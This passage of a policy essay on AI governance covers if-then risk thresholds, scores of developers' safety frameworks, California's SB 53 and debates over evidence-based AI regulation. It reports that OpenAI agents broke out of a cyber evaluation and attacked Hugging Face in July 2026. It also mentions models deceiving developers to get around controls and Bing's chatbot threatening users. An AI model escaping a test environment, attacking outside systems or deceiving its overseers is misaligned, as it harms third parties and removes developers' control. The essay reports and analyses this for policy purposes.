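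*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends risk thresholds that trigger a specific action when crossed, and suggests that competitors could benefit from sharing them. The paper draws on comments from more than 100 participants in an AI safety research conference, including staff of competing companies.

The threshold has to allow for the time it takes to respond. If a capability doubles every *D* months, and up to *d* months can pass between crossing the threshold and having safeguards in place, the threshold should be no higher than

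*danger level / 2^(d/D)*.

Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 16 hours. A developer tests every three months and needs five months to build safeguards, so the longest delay is eight months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the threshold for starting work on safeguards should be 4 hours. A developer who wrongly assumed a seven-month doubling time would set it at about 7 hours, and the time horizon could reach 29 hours before the safeguards were ready. An if-then rule therefore needs regular updates too, although revising one number takes less time than debating the whole response.

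#### What developers have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Most developers left themselves room to decide later on serious steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider". Some measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear explanation. They scored only written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its framework says.

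The frameworks did especially badly on commitments to look for risks that developers did not already know about, where most developers scored near zero. They concentrated on set categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A finding in one of those categories can trigger a planned response, but any other finding has to go through the slow process that if-then rules are meant to avoid. A developer could partly fix this with a general rule, such as a commitment to assess any credible report of a new kind of risk within 30 days and publish its decision.

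Governments are starting to give these frameworks legal force. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, review it yearly and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also describe what would lead them to update it. The state can fine them up to $1 million each time they fail to follow their own framework, which gives them a reason to keep their commitments vague.

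### The attack on Hugging Face

Unlike most research findings, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 got the attention of officials within weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 7 |
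| By 28 July | OpenAI's role is public | 15 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, publish reports | 44 |
| 5–11 September | US Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | 54–60 |
| 30 September | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an industry-wide inquiry | 79 |

The first dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Fortune covered the August reports, Axios reported the Senate inquiry in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Reuters reported the FTC's confirmation.

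European Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI had informed them before going public, according to Financial Express. They said they would decide whether to follow up formally once they had more information. Their power to investigate began only 20 days after the attack. An association of small technology companies complained to Soares that Europe's public response had been "silence".

The August reports took six weeks, and a yearly synthesis would have taken much longer. The UN panel released its report ten days before the attack and will not publish another annual report until 2027. The first two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* came out about a year apart. If the third follows the same schedule, it will appear in February 2027, about seven months after the attack. But a synthesis can compare the attack with other incidents and judge how common such failures are,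 which investigators of a single case cannot do.

The case also moved quickly for reasons that may not apply next time. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it, OpenAI investigated its own agents, and outside investigators could examine the agents' behaviour. Gradual harms, such as a slow rise in fraud or job losses, have no single event to prompt an inquiry.

The attack did not cause everything that followed it. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. The Senate inquiry is more clearly a response to the attack, because the attack is its subject. But opening an inquiry does not change any rule, and US proposals for an AI "kill switch" still have to go through the legislative process.

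SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definitions of such an incident require injury, death or very large damage. Another definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation, so lawyers could argue about whether the law applied.

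### How much evidence to demand

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Past success can also reassure people too much, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

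Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. They note that five of the 17 authors of a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article did not originally disclose. This is a good reason to check who benefits from waiting, but it does not show that the article is wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

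Rishi Bommasani and his coauthors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which are hard to reverse. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other software. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton object to acting on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because nobody has past data to calibrate them. Experts and forecasters disagree about extinction, which gives that objection some support.

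Rules based on early findings can also entrench mistakes. The EU's computing threshold reflects the technology of 2023, and governments and experts have been asking for a change since at least July 2025. Similarly, if a law had used scores on SWE-bench Verified to identify dangerous models, regulators would have had to keep using the benchmark after OpenAI found its faults, until lawmakers replaced it.

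Casper and colleagues reply that the required evidence should depend on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a use, while process rules limit how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Uncertainty can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which produces the missing information. By this argument, even a crude computing threshold can be good enough to decide who must register, since a mistake means only some unnecessary paperwork.

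Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and the UK and the United States one each. They answer the objection that these measures would burden companies by saying that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding ones. Some also fear that the information these measures produce could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues consider that a proper use of evidence, since lawmakers would still have to be persuaded.

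In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules. His working group had also supported using other kinds of evidence, including simulations and deliberate attempts to make systems fail, so that governments would not have to wait for harm to occur before acting.

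The argument for process rules is convincing where they are cheap and easy to change. They can still entrench mistakes, because whoever defines an "incident" decides what officials will hear about. Substantive rules need stronger evidence, but a government can lower the risk of acting early by giving a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless legislators renew it.

Evidence may also fail to reach the people who assess it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law because disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The state may share the reports with other government bodies, but it has to produce only one anonymised summary a year, starting in January 2027. If a developer reports an incident in February 2027, state officials will know about it within 15 days of its discovery, but an outside panel may have to wait until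 January 2028.
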